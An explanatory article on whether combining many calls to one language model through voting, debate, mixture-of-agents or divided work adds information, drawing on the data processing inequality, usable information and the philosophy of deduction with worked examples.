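# Whether combining many instances of a language model adds information or repeats what one instance knows

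## How several calls to one model are combined

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers often run one model many times on a single problem and combine the outputs. The copies may vote on an answer, criticise each other's drafts or each take a piece of the work. An *instance* (much of the literature says "agent") is one running copy with its own prompt and context. A *pipeline* is any arrangement that combines the outputs of several calls or passes them to further calls. The natural comparison is with a *single call*, in which one instance answers once, with whatever thinking budget it has.

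Commercial products have worked this way since at least 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives several examples. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy sets several instances to work on the same task. Anthropic's Claude Research gives instances different subtasks, and its coding tool Claude Code lets them edit the same codebase. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 warns developers that this model delegates to subordinate instances more readily than earlier models did, and suggests capping the number of subordinates.

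All instances of one model share the same weights, so it isn't obvious what information a second instance could add.

### Weights, prompt and context

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Later stages train it to be an assistant that follows instructions. Training then stops, and every call uses the same fixed weights. Learning to predict text also stores a good deal of factual knowledge in the weights. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this stored knowledge parametric memory.

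Everything else reaches the model through its context, the text it can draw on while writing. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any attached documents or search results, and whatever the model has written so far. The prompt is the part someone supplies before the model starts. Developers measure a context's maximum size in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a long conversation approaches the limit, the application replaces it with a summary the model writes. Developers call this compaction, and it can drop details.

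Two instances of the same model have the same information from training and can differ only in what their contexts contain. If one instance has a contract in its context, the other has no information about that contract until a program copies text from the first context to the second.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

Two instances often answer differently even when their contexts are identical. An example question is this word problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023): a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so how many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

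A model produces an answer such as "595" through repeated sampling. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Suppose the model has just written that the number of emeralds is two times another number. Most of the probability for that number may be on 140, the ruby count, with a little on 175, the diamond count. If the software draws 175, the rest of the working builds on it and the answer comes out as 665. A second instance with the same prompt that draws 140 gets 595.

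Raising a setting called temperature makes the software more likely to pick improbable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, but repeated runs can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

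He traced the variation to the load on the server. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to reverse their ranking. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same.

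Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, so developers can no longer adjust the setting on those models. Users of a commercial model therefore mostly get variation between instances whether they want it or not. This randomness is unrelated to the subject matter. It changes which of the model's possible answers appears but adds no facts.

### Voting, debating and merging drafts

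The simplest pipeline is majority voting. Suppose five instances receive the chest problem and return 595, 665, 595, 280 and 595 (the 280 comes from misreading "35 fewer rubies" as 35 rubies). A few lines of ordinary code count the answers and return 595. When all the answers come from one model, the method is called self-consistency, a name introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 samples per question and kept only the final answers. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They called the result a "self-ensemble" because it uses a single model, whereas a conventional ensemble combines several separately trained models. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, such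 as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Essays would require some further measure of whether two of them agree.

In multi-agent debate, each instance answers alone, then receives the original question again with its peers' answers and revises its own. After reading that the others doubled 140, the instance that wrote 665 might correct its answer, but an instance that was right might also switch to a wrong one. After one or more rounds, the pipeline takes a final answer, typically by vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) distinguish three arrangements: every instance sees all the answers, each sees only some neighbours' answers, or one central instance collects the answers and writes the update. They treat a plain vote as a debate with zero rounds, so the two can be compared, and they conclude that discussion adds little.

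Debate between copies of a language model goes back to the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues, but related ideas are older. Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* described intelligence as the joint product of many simple parts. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI systems too capable to check directly by having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. Du and colleagues called their method a "society of minds", after Minsky's phrase, but used no human judge or opposing sides, and all their instances tried to get the right answer. Most of the experiments used three instances of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two rounds of debate.

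| Accuracy reported by Du and colleagues | One instance | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 77% | 81% | 85% |

On arithmetic, the vote barely helped and the debate helped a great deal, which is why the paper drew so much interest. But a debate uses more calls than a vote among the same number of instances, so the last two columns do not compare the methods at an equal number of calls. Du and colleagues also saw debates settle on a wrong answer with apparent confidence.

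Unlike a vote, *mixture-of-agents* can return an answer that none of the earlier instances gave. Several "proposers" write drafts, and an "aggregator" reads the question and all the drafts and writes a new answer, so it could take the ruby count from one draft and the addition from another. Developers can stack this process in layers. As *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the software joins the drafts from one layer to the original prompt and passes the whole text to the next layer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that having the aggregator model write a new answer worked significantly better than having it pick the best draft.

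That comparison used several different models, however, so it provides little evidence about copies of one model. The relevant variant is Self-MoA, which draws all the drafts from one strong model (*VeriMoA*, 2025). *VeriMoA* also notes that the layered design can lose a good draft if an aggregator handles it badly.

### Dividing the work

In the arrangements so far, every instance starts from the same question, but a pipeline can give each instance a different job. Typically a lead instance plans, writes a task description for each worker, and assembles the results. The chest problem is poorly suited to this because a worker counting the emeralds can't start until another has counted the rubies. Finding out what diamonds, rubies and emeralds each fetch at auction today is a better fit, because three workers can search the three markets at the same time.

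*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Anthropic's research product, which is built on this pattern. The lead instance plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off a context that grows past 200,000 tokens. It then starts workers, usually three to five at once. Each worker runs its own searches in its own context and returns a condensed list of findings. The lead decides whether to send out more workers, and at the end another instance matches the claims to their sources. Such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In the version Anthropic evaluated, the lead was Claude Opus 4 and the workers were the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so the instances were not all copies of one model.

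Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a two-instance arrangement that is among the most widely deployed. One instance writes a draft, and another checks it against stated criteria and returns it with comments until it passes or the attempts run out. According to the same guide, important details are often lost after a few handoffs in lead-and-worker systems, because each worker passes on a summary of what it saw.

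Recursive calls divide the work further. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text out of the model's context. Their software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing its parts. The model then writes code to process it. Suppose the text is a ledger of ten thousand treasure chests, far too long for any context window, and the question is how many gems the chests hold in total. The code might split the ledger into entries, call a model to count the gems in each, store the counts and add them up. The calling instance receives only a shortened printout of the code's output, so its own context stays small. Because the calls sit inside a loop, a few lines of code can launch thousands of them, whereas a lead instance writing out every task itself would manage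 a handful.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive calls as a stack of "frames", each holding the text of one call. Each call adds a new frame on top. The running instance has access only to the top frame, and when it finishes, only its answer passes to the frame below. The inner calls sometimes go to a different model. In their GPT-5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent them to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, while the recursive set-up in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses one model at both levels.

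How well the objection that copies can only repeat each other applies depends more on what each call sees than on what the arrangement is called. Voters, debaters and proposers typically share both the weights and the question, while workers and inner calls share at most the weights. A worker with a search tool also brings back text that was in neither the model nor the original prompt.

### Information and better answers

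People usually state the objection in terms of information theory, and it needs only one concept, mutual information. This is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin flip. A witness who saw the coin and always reports it truthfully removes the whole bit, someone who guesses without seeing it removes none, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten removes about 0.53 of a bit on average. Mutual information is written I(Y;C), where Y here is how the coin fell and C is the clue, such as a witness's note. Photocopying the note ten times does not increase I(Y;C). By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no other processing of the clue can increase it either.

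If a witness always lies, the mutual information is again one full bit, because a listener who knows this can infer tails from "heads" and be right every time, but a listener who trusts the witness will always be wrong. Mutual information measures what an ideal reasoner could learn from a clue, and an actual listener may learn much less.

That gap separates two questions that discussions of multi-agent systems often conflate: whether a pipeline contains more information about the answer than a single call already has in its weights and prompt, and whether it answers better. In the treasure chest problem, extra instances add no information about the total because the prompt already fixes it at 595. A single call will still sometimes write 665, and a vote among five may do so less often. The vote can therefore be useful even though the copies share weights, but a better score doesn't show that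 they found out anything new.

If a user asks what a chest sold for last week, and the price is in neither the prompt nor the training data, a thousand instances could all vote for the same figure and be no closer to the truth. One instance with a search tool could look the price up. The pipeline would then contain more information than a single call without search, but it could still give a worse answer if the lead instance, which writes the final answer, left the price out.

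## The argument that copies of a model cannot add information

People who object to running many copies of one model usually ask where an improvement would come from. Every copy has the same weights, so if the prompts also match, the first copy could have written anything the second one writes. People raise much the same objection to training new models on text that older models wrote. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, defends that practice.

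The rhetorical question doesn't say whether the improvement would be a new fact or just fewer mistakes. Spelled out for a question with one correct answer, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every instance in the pipeline has the same evidence, C, which consists of the model's weights and the text in its context. The single call has C too.
2. Nothing else that bears on the answer enters the pipeline while it runs. The random draws that make instances differ are unrelated to the answer.
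3. The single call can draw on all of C, however long C is.
4. The single call makes the best possible use of whatever it draws on.
5. Therefore no pipeline can be right more often than the single call.

Premises 1 and 2 alone prove only the weaker claim that whatever the instances write contains no information about the answer beyond what C contains. A conclusion about correct answers also requires premises 3 and 4, which are claims about how well language models read and reason.

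### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the correct answer, C the shared evidence and M everything the instances write. By premise 2, M depends on Y only through C, so an ideal reasoner who already had C would learn nothing more about Y from M. This is called a Markov chain and written Y → C → M. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the random draws are unrelated to Y.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that in any such chain

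I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

In lecture slides for a Duke University course on information theory, Yao Xie summarizes the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

The proof needs one identity, the chain rule for mutual information. It splits the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in two different ways:

I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C)

I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)

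The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". So I(Y;M|C) is what M adds for someone who already has C, and in a Markov chain that is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M).

I(Y;M) can't exceed I(Y;C), because the difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|M), which is never negative. This difference is the information the message loses, and it can be zero even when the message is tiny. In the treasure chest problem, "595" captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. Xie also notes that people can sometimes throw data away and lose nothing.

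A coin flip illustrates the theorem. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and C is a note that matches the coin 80% of the time. Before reading the note, a person has one bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards the uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.722 bits, so the note carries 0.278 bits of information about the coin. An instance copies the note into a message, M, and gets it wrong 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to the coin. The message matches the coin when the note and the copying are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The message therefore carries 0.173 bits, which is 0.105 fewer than the note.

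| What the reader goes by | Matches the coin | Information about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The note | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| Ten exact copies of the note | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| One message with a 10% copying error | 74% | 0.173 bits |
| Majority of three such messages, with independent copying errors | 78.3% | 0.246 bits |
| Majority of three separate notes, each 80% reliable, with independent errors | 89.6% | 0.518 bits |

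Ten exact copies of a note provide no more evidence than one, though ten notes that all read "heads" can look overwhelming. If ten witnesses had watched the coin separately, each with an independent one-in-five chance of error, and all wrote "heads", the odds in favour of heads would be about a million to one. With ten copies of one witness's note, the odds are still four to one.

A vote among three imperfect messages is more accurate than any one of them, because the copying errors are independent and tend to cancel. But voting corrects only the copying errors. Adding more messages would bring the vote's accuracy closer to 80% but not above it, because all the messages come from the same note, which is wrong one time in five. A vote among separate notes isn't limited to 80%.

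Several answers sampled from one prompt are like copies of one note, each with its own copying errors. The software makes an independent random draw for each answer, which makes them easy to mistake for separate witnesses, but all their evidence about the correct answer comes through the same C.

### From bits to wrong answers

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, applied the theorem to language models. C is the full context available to a single call, including its earlier reasoning, and M is the messages or summaries that instances in a pipeline pass to each other. They write M = g(C), where g is the possibly random process that turns the context into messages, and the inequality follows directly.

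Tran and Kiela also compare error rates, because developers care more about wrong answers than about bits. They define Pₑ(X) as the lowest error rate that any decision rule could reach using only X, where X is anything a reader might see. They show that Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

For any rule that reads the messages M and returns an answer, a reader with the full context C can match its error rate. The reader generates messages from C exactly as the pipeline would, including its randomness, and applies the same rule, so the answers have the same probabilities. The best rule for C therefore can't be worse than the best rule for M.

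In the coin example, a reader who relies on the message is wrong 26% of the time. A reader of the note could match that error rate by copying the note with a deliberate 10% error rate and relying on the copy, but would be wrong only 20% of the time by relying on the note itself.

The paper's experiments hold the number of thinking tokens equal, but the proof doesn't account for tokens, and a single call can need many of them to imitate a pipeline. To imitate a pipeline of five instances, the call would have to produce everything those instances wrote before it could apply the final rule. The proof establishes that some rule for reading C is at least as good as the pipeline, but on its own it gives no reason to think a real model could carry out that rule within the same token budget.

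### The same limit for decisions

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, reached the same limit through decision theory. Their version covers situations where some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, a customer service pipeline does more harm by wrongly paying out a large refund than by wrongly asking for a receipt.

They model a pipeline as a network without loops, in which each node is a stage that receives information and acts on it. A debate fits this description if every call in every round counts as its own node. All the nodes share a common signal, B, which includes the base model, the prompt and any retrieved documents that the stages have in common. A node may also receive a private signal from outside, such as the result of a database lookup. The nodes send each other messages, and the last one takes an action.

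Ao and colleagues compare this network with a single central decision maker who sees every outside signal that reached any node. This decision maker is Bayesian: it knows the correct probability of each possible answer given those signals, and it picks the action with the lowest expected loss. They prove in Proposition 6 that the network's expected loss can never be lower than the central decision maker's. The network's final action depends on the truth only through the outside signals, so the network is just a partly random way of choosing an action from those signals, and the central decision maker already chooses the best one. The result holds for any way of scoring mistakes, as long as the penalties are bounded.

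Suppose there are no private signals, every stage works from B, and the last stage can only receive a transcript of limited size. By Theorem 7, the best possible network then does exactly as well as the best way of compressing B down to that size. To prove this, Ao and colleagues construct a network with two nodes, one that compresses and one that answers, and show that it can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. On this account, a team of planners, critics and reviewers that share their evidence can do no better than the best summary of that evidence at the same length.

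Suppose the last stage has to report a probability for each possible answer, and its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so lower is better. Working from a message M instead of the full information H raises the lowest achievable average score by I(Y;H|M), the same leftover term as in the proof of the data processing inequality. These losses add up along a chain of handoffs. If a second instance copies the coin message with another 10% error rate, the result matches the coin 69.2% of the time, and the information falls from 0.173 bits to 0.109. The number of handoffs doesn't determine the total loss, because a handoff that leaves the last stage with the right probabilities adds no loss, while a single bad summary can lose almost everything.

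Ao and colleagues ran experiments alongside the theorems, giving gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. A single call was right 90.7% of the time. When the question went through a relay of instances, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two instances, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. Accuracy was 75.2% in a three-instance relay that passed on probabilities.

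The drops are large, and the last figure fits the idea that the format of a message matters more than the number of stages. But these results don't test Proposition 6, which compares a network with an ideal decision maker. Because gpt-4.1-mini is not an ideal decision maker, a relay that scored 95% would have been just as compatible with the proposition. Lost information can't fully explain the five-instance result either, because a final instance that received no useful information could still have scored about 25% by guessing. Something else must have gone wrong in the relay, perhaps in how the last instance gave its answer.

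### When the last call still has the question

Tran and Kiela compare a reader of the full context, C, with a reader of only the messages, M. In a debate, each instance has both, because it gets the question again alongside its peers' answers. By the chain rule, C and M together provide I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) of information about Y. The second term is zero, so the total is I(Y;C), and the messages neither help nor harm an ideal reader.

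*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on how to compare multi-agent systems fairly, gives a version of this result that allows for private evidence. Every instance receives the shared evidence, X_shared, and each of the K instances also receives one private piece, labelled X₁ to X_K. The instances then exchange messages for any number of rounds under any rules, and the transcript records everything they write.

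Proposition 3.1 assumes only that the private pieces, taken together, add no information about the answer once the shared part is known, i.e. I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0. The transcript then adds none either, and the best accuracy anyone could reach from the question plus the transcript equals the best accuracy from the question alone. This again follows from the data processing inequality, since the transcript is a partly random function of the shared and private evidence.

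Giving every instance the same prompt and nothing else is the simplest way to meet the condition, and it is the usual set-up for voting and debate. The words "taken together" matter when the prompts differ, because pieces of evidence that are uninformative on their own can determine the answer in combination. A positive value doesn't guarantee a better result, because the instances must still report their evidence, pass it on intact and interpret it correctly.

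### Where the premises can fail

All three theorems are mathematically correct, so the argument for premise 5 can fail only if one of the other premises is false. Each of those premises holds for some pipelines but not others.

The argument assumes a single shared context, which is missing when three workers each search a different auction market. None of the three has the others' results, and a single call that ran no searches has none of them. The workers' messages are then not a function of that call's context, so Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't apply to the comparison. The result from Ao and colleagues still applies, but only because their central decision maker is given every private signal. It shows that a pipeline can't beat a decision maker who has read everything its members read. That is a fairly weak claim, since a developer may be choosing between the pipeline and a call that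 has read none of it.

Outside evidence can add information more directly. Ao and colleagues prove that an additional signal at the final stage can never raise the lowest achievable loss, and that a signal that isn't redundant lowers it for at least some ways of scoring mistakes. By their account, an instance that only rereads a draft leaves this limit unchanged, while running a test can lower it. In one of their experiments, gpt-4.1-mini correctly answered 24.3% of questions about a made-up knowledge base without a tool and 82.7% with one.

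This supports using multiple instances less than it might seem to, because the gain came from the tool, and a single call can use a tool too. Ao and colleagues warn that published comparisons often credit better coordination when the systems also differed in their tools, their retrieved documents or the length of their transcripts. A fair test would give both sides the same outside evidence. If the pipeline still did better, the explanation would have to involve one of the remaining premises, about how well the single call uses the information it has.

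One of these is that nothing gets lost in a long context. Tran and Kiela state this assumption and then relax it by supposing that a model in effect works from a damaged version of C, with some parts missing or mixed up with distractions. The messages still can't contain more information than C itself, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they contain less than the damaged version, which is what the single call now works from. In the coin example, if the single call misreads the note 15% of the time, its reading matches the coin only 71% of the time, and the message, at 74%, is more accurate. Something like this could happen if the instances that wrote the message each had only a short stretch of text to read.

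Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, note that the central decision maker in Ao and colleagues' theorem has unlimited capacity, so having too much to read never makes its decisions worse. They think much of the disagreement about multi-agent systems comes from assumptions like this one. They also describe a theorem by Tang and colleagues that seems to point the other way. In that model, the relative advantage of several instances over one grows without bound as a task gets more steps. But the pipeline makes several calls at every step where the single agent makes one, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the extra calls. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about how much a single agent can read and how many calls the pipeline gets.

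The remaining issue is that I(Y;C) and Pₑ(C) both assume an ideal reader. In the treasure chest problem, the prompt determines the total, so the theorems cap any pipeline's accuracy at 100%. That bound is correct, but it doesn't help in practice a developer whose model sometimes writes 665.

A real single call is more like one of the imperfect messages in the coin example than like the note, because it has good evidence but makes some avoidable errors in using it. Replacing one message with a vote among three raises the match rate from 74% to 78.3%. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since neither figure exceeds 80%. So the inference to premise 5 fails here even though the vote adds no new information.

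*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* makes this objection more bluntly, arguing that the data processing inequality, "like most impossibility proofs, means much less than meets the eye", because nobody can run the ideal reasoning it presupposes. In chess, for example, the rules already determine which moves are best, so a strong program's games contain no information beyond the rules. But the games do contain the results of a great deal of computation, and a weaker player can learn from them. The essay similarly argues that real models with blind spots can gain from joining a panel of models, even though an ideal model would gain nothing.

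The essay goes too far when it calls the inequality irrelevant. The inequality explains why no amount of computation can reveal what a chest sold for last week. It is much less useful when the evidence is sufficient and the difficulty is working out what follows from it. The relevant quantity is then usable information, the part of the evidence that a reader with limited computation can turn into better predictions. The inequality does not limit how much usable information a second pass might add.

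None of this makes pipelines a good use of money. If a model can gain from more computation on the same prompt, a developer can provide it by letting one instance think for longer, taking a vote or running a debate. Proposition 3.1 assumes an ideal reader and no outside feedback. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that real models do improve when they use more computation on the same prompt, and that communication is one way of using it. The proposition therefore "implies no inequality between debate and self-consistency at equal tokens".

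Under the proposition's assumptions, neither messages between identical instances nor a vote among them adds information. Debate and voting therefore have the same ceiling, which a single ideal call would also reach, so the proposition doesn't establish which works better for the same number of tokens. Which one brings a real model closer to that ceiling depends on how often instances correct each other's mistakes and how often they talk each other out of right answers. *PACE* hypothesizes that debate among instances with the same prompt won't beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens, but it labels this an empirical principle, "not a theorem", and tests it by experiment.

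## Information a model holds and information it can use

The argument that copies add no information depends on the assumption that a reader draws every consequence of the evidence at once. Philosophers of logic found problems with the same assumption decades before language models existed.

### A theorem adds nothing to its axioms

On the standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out, and its size in bits is −log₂ of the statement's probability. "The die shows six" rules out five of six outcomes and carries 2.58 bits, while "the die shows six or it doesn't" rules out nothing and carries zero bits. In a valid deduction, the premises already rule out everything the conclusion rules out, so the conclusion adds no information. By this measure, someone who accepts the axioms of geometry gains no information from Pythagoras's theorem.

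The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973, because it leaves logic and mathematics without an obvious point. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) review the classic replies in *The enduring scandal of deduction*. Carl Hempel held that a theorem is new only in a psychological sense. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a good enough notation anyone could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. The truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, is such a notation for the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But the table doubles in length with each added elementary statement, and with 50 of them it has over a quadrillion rows. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

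D'Agostino and Floridi take this as an objection to the measure itself. They find it odd to credit someone with information that no feasible procedure could extract. They instead grade deductions by how much temporary supposition each one needs. For example, the premises might be that a ruby is in chest A or chest B, that the captain is lying if it's in A, and that the captain is lying if it's in B. To conclude that the captain is lying, a reasoner has to suppose first that the ruby is in A and then that it is in B, although the premises establish neither. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions virtual information. A reasoner who can't make any reaches only the shallow consequences of the premises. Each extra level of nested supposition lets the reasoner reach more consequences but requires more computation.

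Even if Hempel was right that deduced conclusions are new only in a psychological sense, that does little to support the case against using many copies. Developers want correct answers, and a model can't report a consequence it hasn't drawn.

Factoring is another example. 8,633 is the product of two primes, and an ideal reader would gain zero bits from hearing that they are 89 and 97, because the number determines them. Someone with a pencil who tries each prime in turn, starting from 2, needs 24 divisions to find them, but checking them takes only one multiplication.

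With known methods, factoring a large number takes far more steps than multiplying two large numbers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) reports that the school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest factoring method known at the time needed roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n, which eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. Most encryption on the internet depended on factoring being so much slower than multiplying.

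Aaronson also uses the gap to explain what it means to know a number. The largest known prime in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also specifies exactly one number, and a program could be guaranteed to find it eventually, but we wouldn't call it a known prime. Aaronson suggests that we know a fast way to produce the digits of the first number and no comparably fast way that provably produces the digits of the second. The essay opens with Alan Turing's warning against assuming that when a fact is presented to a mind, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously". The fourth premise of the argument against copies makes that assumption about a single call.

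### A measure that depends on the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a stated family of readers, V. Each reader f in the family takes a source x and returns a probability for every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the best average score any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V

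H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for readers who get no source at all. Usable information is the difference the source makes:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, I(Y;X). It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that readers be able to ignore the source. If V includes a reader that predicts each answer at its true frequency, usable information can't exceed I(Y;X). The uncertainty without the source, H_V(Y|∅), is then the ordinary uncertainty about Y, and no limited reader can finish with less uncertainty than an ideal one.

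A small example shows how processing can increase usable information. A coin starts heads up, and a list gives four instructions, each equally likely to be "turn" or "leave". The list determines how the coin ends up, so it carries one bit about the final face. But if a reader can combine only two items of text at a time, the final face remains a fifty-fifty guess, because whichever two instructions the reader picks, the other two could still go either way.

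One of these readers can write a note giving the combined effect of instructions 1 and 2. A second reader can combine that note with instruction 3 and write another note. A third can then combine the second note with instruction 4 and get the right answer every time.

| Text available | Information about the final face | Usable by a two-item reader |
|---|---|---|
| The four instructions | 1 bit | 0 bits |
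| Instructions plus a note on 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Instructions plus a note on 1, 2 and 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The notes contain only information that was in the list, and the three readers are equally limited. The data processing inequality still holds for the middle column, but no such law applies to the last column.

Xu and colleagues use decryption as an example. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover a message from its encrypted form, so the two versions have the same mutual information with the answer to any question about the message. But a reader of ordinary language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the decrypted one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a milder case, in which a source encodes the answer in a strongly nonlinear way and a reader limited to linear formulas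 can use little of that information.

These gains are relative to the chosen family, V. Someone has to do the decrypting, and if V had included readers who decrypt first, usable information would not have increased. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a further call to a model will help, but it does show that one can help without new evidence.

### More access under the same ceiling

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, come to a similar distinction from a more sceptical direction. They argue that training a model to imitate its own output gives it no direction in which to improve, and they accept the data processing inequality without reservation. But they separate the total information in fixed evidence from the part that a procedure with a limited budget b can extract:

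I_b^acc(M;D,B) = the highest I(M;A(D,B)), over all procedures A within budget b

The usable information stays the same or rises as the budget grows, but it never exceeds I(M;D,B), where M is the unknown thing, D is the data and B is the background information.

Their example is a list of n positions with a single 1 at position M and zeros everywhere else. The whole list identifies M, but a procedure that inspects only the first b positions gains an average of

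log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits.

If one of eight treasure chests holds a ruby, learning which one gives three bits of information. Someone who opens four chests finds the ruby half the time and gains all three bits. Otherwise, the ruby is in one of the other four chests and they gain one bit, so the average gain is two bits. Opening two chests gives 1.06 bits on average. Opening seven always gives all three, because if those seven are empty, the ruby must be in the eighth.

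A second instance raises the total from two bits to three if it opens the other four chests, but adds nothing if it opens the same four. The first instance would also reach three bits if it could open twice as many chests.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create information. They study how much a learner with limited computing time can get out of a training dataset. Among programs that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. That program's length is the *epiplexity*, S_T, which represents structure the learner can pick up. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which represents whatever looks random to that learner.

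Most of what Finzi and colleagues prove about creating information concerns the random part. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can tell apart from true randomness. Theorem 12 shows that for fast readers, running one raises the entropy by more than n − k − nε − c bits, where ε is the small advantage of the best fast test at telling the output from true randomness and c is a constant. So a deterministic program can create nearly n − k bits of apparent randomness. But by Theorem 9, the epiplexity of the output stays almost constant, so there is next to nothing in it to learn. Theorem 10, which concerns structure, proves only that for some sequences of datasets, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of dataset size, a rate that Finzi and colleagues call very modest. These results assume that certain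 cryptographic functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Their evidence that computation creates learnable structure comes from training language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Each update sets every cell by a simple rule based on that cell and its two neighbours. Rules 15, 30 and 54 are about equally simple to write down. The models quickly mastered rule 15, so it produced little of either kind of information. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high.

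This only indirectly supports running more calls on a question, because epiplexity counts structure whether or not it bears on a given task, and turning a seed into apparent noise makes a text harder to use. Another experiment in the paper is more relevant. Some models predicted the final row under rule 54 directly, while others wrote out the intermediate rows first. The second group did worse with little computation but abruptly did better beyond a certain amount, probably because those models had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

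### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

In the examples so far, the evidence was in the prompt, but a similar gap exists for information stored in a model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model might be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there.

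Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without thinking. Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The models had no search tool, so the improvement came from better access to what was already in the weights.

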